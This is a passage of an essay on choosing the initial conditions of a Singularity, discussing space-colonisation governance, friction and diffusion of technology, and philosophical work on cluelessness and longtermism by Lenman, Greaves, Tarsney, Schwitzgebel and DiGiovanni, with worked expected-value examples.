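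The assumption about property rights matters most for anyone choosing initial conditions. When another list member suggested that colonists might enforce rights themselves, Hanson replied that the frontier already moves at the fastest speed anyone can sustain, so catching a colonist who had slipped ahead would take roughly exponentially more resources the larger the lead. Punishment afterwards is therefore impractical, but someone could still stop a probe before it leaves. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". If they don't coordinate, selection determines how colonists behave. Whether they do may depend on arrangements people make before the first launch.

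One such arrangement is Forethought's "nightwatchman", a superintelligent enforcer that every probe would carry and that would stay more powerful than anything else in the new colony. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's stars, wasting resources on a race, creating suffering on a vast scale or risking the destruction of the universe, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. Forethought considers this necessary because distant colonies would slowly drift from their founders' cultures, and among so many star systems some would be bound to go wrong. Even if defence-dominance protected the borders between colonies, the values inside them could still change.

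Forethought admits the proposal is itself a form of lock-in. A bad code could block moral progress everywhere, and a single flaw could affect every colony if the enforcers were identical. Forethought would therefore let legitimate authorities update the code, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow code. Delaying the first launches would give people more time to choose that code.

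### Friction on Earth

Hanson's selection would take thousands of years, but some of his commentators in 1998 expected more ordinary forces to weaken a Singularity straight away. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that a simple "resistive term" removes the singularity from any equation. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that power failures and other faults would slow a group that was racing ahead. The group would still need physical supplies, and might have to protect them from everyone left behind.

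More expected superintelligences to depend on slower people and organisations. He gave the example of computers, which businesses had used for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become clearly more productive. On this view, change would speed up impressively but never become abrupt.

Friction of this kind would give people more time to correct mistakes using feedback, which makes an imperfect start less dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily erase the starting distribution of power. Friction can remove the effect of a starting position, as when a pendulum comes to rest at the same point wherever it was released, or preserve it, as when a parked car stays put on a hill. Courts, contracts and property registers could soften the disruption from superintelligence while also keeping existing owners in place.

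The spread of technology does more to reduce differences. In his comment on Vinge, Sandberg observed that mobile phones in Sweden had gone from toys for the rich in the 1980s to common possessions by 1998. The United States couldn't keep nuclear weapons to itself, and he expected rivals and early prototypes to make a monopoly on superintelligence unlikely too. But he saw that new technology can help its owners get the next one first, so the outcome depends on whether knowledge spreads faster than it grows.

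The faster the growth, the further behind a delay in copying leaves a country. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year, a country that copies everything two years late is only about 6 per cent behind, compared with the fourfold gap that Binder described for production that doubles every year. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that human labour would soon be worthless, and that whoever could spend most on running AI would have the greatest mental abilities. Friction would offset the leader's advantage only if it slowed the leader more than its rivals, and a leader with better AI might overcome it sooner.

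### Lasting conditions and the people who choose them

Personal wealth is the starting condition an individual can most easily change. It will last only if property rights survive and nobody redistributes it, and a larger share for one person means a smaller share for someone else. *Contra AI 2040* warns that people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze at AGI may take reckless risks to get rich first and resist safety measures that might delay their profits. That expectation could therefore make the transition more dangerous even if the distribution never freezes.

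The number of parties that hold real power after the transition may stay fixed for a long time. A single winner could end the competition that has always caused power to change hands, and Forethought fears that people who seek that position are unusually likely to be cruel. Several secure powers could preserve more than one set of values, although a reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would then determine which of them lasted. Governments and AI companies have the most influence over how many powers remain, because they decide who gets the computers and the most capable models, but they also have the strongest interest in being the single winner.

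Rules about claims in space are easier to agree on now, while nobody can settle another star system or knows who will be able to do so first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it has no enforcement agency and leaves the ownership of extracted resources in dispute. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that safeguards from the Cold War no longer serve their purpose. New rules would have little effect after a Singularity unless the agents able to break them had reasons to obey, or machines enforced them from the first launch.

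A procedure for changing the initial rules may be the most valuable thing to lock in, because it would let later people correct mistakes that nobody can foresee now. It would have to be difficult enough to use that a would-be dictator couldn't exploit it, while still allowing reforms to pass. Nobody knows how difficult that should be in a civilisation of superintelligences, and constitutions written for people offer only a rough guide.

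Vinge wrote that "we" have the freedom to establish initial conditions, but very few people have much of that freedom. In *AI 2040*, two governments make the main decision for everyone else. Voters, employees and customers can put pressure on governments and companies, but each person usually has only a slight effect and will probably never find out what it was.

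## Lenman's bandit: choosing when the long-run effects cannot be foreseen

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman (2000) imagines a bandit who raids a village in ancient Germany and, on a merciful impulse, spares a pregnant woman. Some 2,000 years later, her descendant Adolf Hitler is born. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, replaces the bandit with a doctor who saves the woman's life.

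It doesn't follow that the bandit should have killed her. Her death would also have prevented the births of all her other descendants, and the people who took their place might have included someone worse than Hitler. Even now, nobody can tell whether killing her would have led to a better history.

Lenman used the case against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. The argument runs roughly as follows:

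1. Many acts change who is born later, and those people's acts change who is born after them.
2. These effects continue for as long as there are people, so together they are far larger than the effects anyone foresees.
3. Nobody can foresee whether they will be good or bad overall.
4. Nobody therefore has grounds to think that one act has better consequences than another.
5. If only consequences matter, nobody can tell right from wrong.

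Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the argument to Hitler. His decision to begin the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist could hardly know whether he acted wrongly. We do know that he did, so on this argument consequentialism is false. The notes suggest in reply that the Holocaust might have happened even without him. Some events may be attractors that history would have reached by another route, but the difficulty remains unless this is true of nearly all important events.

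Non-consequentialists can have this problem too. Anyone who chooses a starting condition partly for its results, as Vinge advised, needs some reason to expect better results from it than from the alternatives.

### Effects that cancel in expectation

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better. Even helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child it is. That child's whole life is then partly a consequence of the help.

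She rejects two attempts to escape this conclusion. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an act to ripples on a pond, which soon fade. But the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects will cancel out, but they do so only partly. Suppose an act has one foreseen benefit and 10,000 unforeseen effects of the same size, each equally likely to be good or bad. After cancelling, the unforeseen effects leave a net good or harm that is on average about 80 times the foreseen benefit, and the act has only a 50.4 per cent chance of doing more good than harm.

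The foreseen benefit is still a reason to act. The **expected value** of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each unforeseen effect in the example has an expected value of zero, so the expected value of the act equals the foreseen benefit. In the same way, a gambler about to bet a pound on each of 10,000 fair coin tosses should accept a free pound, even though the tosses will almost entirely determine whether he goes home richer.

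Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the **principle of indifference**, which treats possibilities as equally probable when no evidence favours any of them. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. It gave two different probabilities that Clemmensen's superintelligence would wipe out humanity, depending on how we grouped its possible motives.

Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must be right, even if nobody has yet worked out the exact restrictions. Medical researchers rely on one when they interpret a trial, because they have to decide how plausible each result was beforehand. The principle also seems clearly to apply to the old lady, since for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Mason (2004) is less confident, arguing in *Consequentialism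 and the Principle of Indifference* that nobody can independently defend the principle, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical reasoning altogether.

### Reasons that conflict

Greaves calls the problem in these cases **simple cluelessness**, and thinks it harmless. **Complex cluelessness** about two acts, A and B, is more serious, and has three conditions:

1. There are reasons to think that A's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than B's.
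2. There are also reasons to think that B's would tend to be much better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. The children it saves may later have children of their own, and lower child mortality may also change how many children other families have. The resulting change in population could do more good or harm than the nets themselves. Outside funding might also make governments less likely to provide good healthcare. The arguments about these effects concern different subjects and rely on different evidence, so they aren't symmetrical, and nobody can assume that they cancel out.

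One way to describe this state of mind is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an act has a certain benefit of 1, and its effect on population will add either a gain of 100 or a loss of 100. If q is the probability of the gain, the act's expected value is:

1 + 100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 99

The result is −19 if q is 0.4 and +21 if q is 0.6. Someone whose evidence supports no particular number between 0.4 and 0.6 can't say whether the act is better than doing nothing.

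Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this situation. The most permissive allows an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. Here it would let people simply pick between acting and doing nothing. She thinks this misses the discomfort people feel, and tentatively prefers a rule under which there is no definite fact about whether the act is permissible. She also concedes that the sceptics may be right that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it, which would leave no special problem.

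Ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or take a new job, often meet the same three conditions. Most people cope with these decisions, and Greaves suspects that being unable to decide would be a disorder rather than good reasoning. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even the bandit's case harder than she believes.

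### Which kind a Singularity presents

The initial conditions of a Singularity include both kinds. A chance meeting between two researchers might eventually lead to a kinder superintelligence or a crueller one, and we have no reason to expect one more than the other. Like moving Mercury a few centimetres, the meeting may change the outcome without changing the odds of a good one. People preparing for a Singularity therefore don't need to worry about such details, even if their effects are large.

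Most deliberate policies are complex cases. Slowing development gives the makers of a superintelligence more time to test its values, but may give the lead to a rival who tests less. Dividing power among several superintelligences guards against a single tyrant, but may cause a war or a wasteful race to colonize space. There is no reason to expect the two sides to balance exactly.

Complex cluelessness depends on what people know, so research can sometimes end it. Without simulations, for example, nobody would know which way to move Neptune to make the Solar System safer. Nobody can simulate a Singularity that well, but people can study parts of it, such as how training changes a model's values.

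In some cases, nearly all the known reasons are on one side. Vinge feared a hard takeoff during an arms race because frightened people would take very large risks, and it is hard to find an equally strong reason to expect good results from their haste.

### How long a difference lasts

Even if we know which initial conditions are better, their advantage may soon disappear. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) models how much this matters for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts may affect the far future.

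In the model, people try to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Later events that have nothing to do with their effort can end its influence. For example, a civilisation that survives one catastrophe because of their work may die in another. If they fail and humanity dies out, a new intelligent species may evolve and take its place. After the first such event, it no longer matters whether they succeeded. If these events happen at an average rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is:

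e^(−rt)

At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the influence has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, because e⁻¹ is about 0.37. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent, which is roughly 8,000 times lower.

The expected value of the effort is:

EV = p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the effort raises the probability of the better state, and V(t) is how much better that state is, per year, at time t. The integral adds up the benefits from time zero until the universe can no longer support life. Tarsney sets time zero 1,000 years from now and assumes that people can foresee only broad trends that far ahead.

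He applies the model to a choice between two uses of a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that spending it on preventing human extinction would raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately low figure. If people never leave the Solar System, V stays at about 6 billion years of life per year. Ignoring the distant end of the integral gives an EV of pV/r, or 0.00012/r. This exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year.

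If people settle other stars, V grows roughly as the cube of time, and preventing extinction is the better choice whenever the rate is below about 0.0135 per cent a year. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the rate in this case.

| Nullifying events per year | Chance of none in 1,000 years | Value compared with public health |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.0003 |
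| 0.01% | 90% | 3 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 33,000 |

Nobody knows the rate, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours the long term. If there is at least one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars, and one in a thousand that the rate will then be no higher than one in a million per year, preventing extinction is worth at least 47 times as much as public health. But he is uneasy about this result, because the case for the far future may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and it may be wrong to let such tiny probabilities outweigh thousands of lives saved now.

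Tarsney expects the effects of improving institutions or values to be less lasting than those of preventing extinction, because people can undo the improvements later or might have made them anyway. Lock-in after a Singularity could change this by bringing r close to zero. But the model assumes that people have correctly identified the better state, so it addresses the worry that their influence will fade, not Greaves's worry that they may be making things worse.

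### A billion years ahead

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that no one can justifiably expect a present act to do a significant amount of good a billion or more years from now. One of his reasons is that any act has some chance, however small, of producing infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Infinite good minus infinite bad has no definite value, and adding a finite benefit doesn't change that.

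The same would apply to lending a neighbour a ladder, which has some tiny chance of infinite effects. Schwitzgebel concludes that we should stop counting consequences beyond some distance in time. But we could instead conclude that adding everything up is the wrong way to compare acts. If two acts have the same chances of every infinite effect, and one also saves a life, that one is clearly better, whatever the totals are.

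A second argument is about cluelessness. Schwitzgebel holds that, on this scale, we can't justifiably think even nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones. A war might, for instance, teach the survivors a caution that later saves their descendants. But having a story on each side doesn't make the two stories equally plausible. The survivors might also learn to build more weapons, and a large enough war would leave no survivors.

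He also argues that the chance of a lasting benefit becomes negligible as the uncertainties accumulate. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), he made the similar point that if humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century, it won't last a million years. Its chance of surviving those 10,000 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But nobody can be that sure the risk will stay so high. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it will soon fall almost to zero, the overall chance of surviving is about 1 per cent.

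Schwitzgebel's limit of a billion years leaves plenty of room for planning. People who want everyone now alive to survive a Singularity don't need to know what will happen to the Galaxy. But the limit might come much sooner if superhuman minds speed up progress as much as Vinge expected, because the reliability of forecasts presumably depends on how much has happened rather than how many years have passed.

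### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities helps only with outcomes that people can describe. In 1930 chemists introduced a family of gases called CFCs as safe coolants for refrigerators. They could not have foreseen the danger to the ozone layer by weighing the known risks, because nobody suspected it until the 1970s. Similarly, in 1998 Clemmensen named seven motives for a superintelligence but knew that he had not listed them all.

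In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) bases a more general argument on this problem, which he calls **unawareness**. He proposes judging a strategy by an expected value that includes the outcomes nobody has thought of. We have little basis for estimating how good, bad or likely those outcomes are, so the expected value is a wide range. He argues that we can't use these ranges to say that one strategy is better than another, and that people who want to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future, should therefore suspend judgement about which strategy does so.

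Unknown outcomes cancel out when people help the old lady, but they would cancel out here only if the strategies were symmetric, and the strategies are often very different. A law that delays superintelligence and a programme to build it quickly have different kinds of effects, so there is no obvious reason to think their unknown effects are equally good.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an essay written in reply, accepts that unknown outcomes may overturn our conclusions. It objects that trying to estimate an act's effect on the welfare of the whole world makes a hard task harder, and recommends starting, as people usually do, with the reasons for and against particular acts. This approach doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni, because a good reason to expect a local benefit is not by itself a reason to expect the world as a whole to be better off.

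A stronger reply is that the argument may also rule out reasonable everyday decisions. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic can't list all its possible consequences either, but she can justifiably expect it to help her patient. Her aim is narrow, so fewer of the unlisted consequences could defeat it. Anyone choosing the initial conditions of a Singularity can narrow their aim in the same way. Preventing the first superintelligence from killing the people now alive is still difficult, but unknown events in other galaxies can't turn success into failure, as they could if the aim were the greatest total welfare over all of time.

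Narrowing the aim leaves out people who will live later. They may have the most to gain or lose from a Singularity, and they don't matter less just because we can't foresee what will help them.

### Preparing without forecasts

Another response is to stop relying on predictions. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz called the question of predictability "irrelevant". They held that preparing for the future doesn't require accurate prediction, but does require a foundation of knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time.

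Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that everything on their list relies on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and attention to the present helps only if present trends indicate something about what comes next. People must also predict which institutions will be resilient. He had already argued in 1998 that total unpredictability would make planning for a Singularity pointless, and here he extended the point to plans that seem to need no forecast.

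The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Crow and Sarewitz rejected the need for accurate prediction, while Bostrom agreed that flexible plans are often wise and insisted only that they need some prediction. He added that predictions don't always get worse with distance. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. There may also be traps that people can avoid only by foreseeing them, because they wouldn't survive to learn from the mistake.

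A small calculation shows how much foresight a flexible plan needs. Suppose there are two policies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 50. Waiting costs 10, but later decision-makers will know more and will choose correctly with probability q. Waiting is better if:

100q − 10 > 50

This is true when q is above 0.6. People can therefore have good reason to wait even if they have no idea which policy is better, but they need a forecast about the people who will decide. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that someone will seize control in the meantime and make both policies impossible, leaving nothing of value, q has to be above about 0.86.

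Keeping options open therefore still requires a forecast, but an easier one than predicting the distant future. ISEE-3's engineers, for example, only had to expect that fuel and a radio would be useful wherever the spacecraft went. During a Singularity, reliable ways to monitor a powerful system and shut it down might be useful for many purposes too.

But only a spacecraft's controllers can use its fuel, whereas anyone who gains power over a superintelligence can use that power. An institution that can correct bad values can also abandon good ones. Before leaving a decision open, people have to judge who is likely to make it later, what those decision-makers will want, and whether they will have time to learn anything first. Nobody can make those judgements with much confidence about a hard takeoff.
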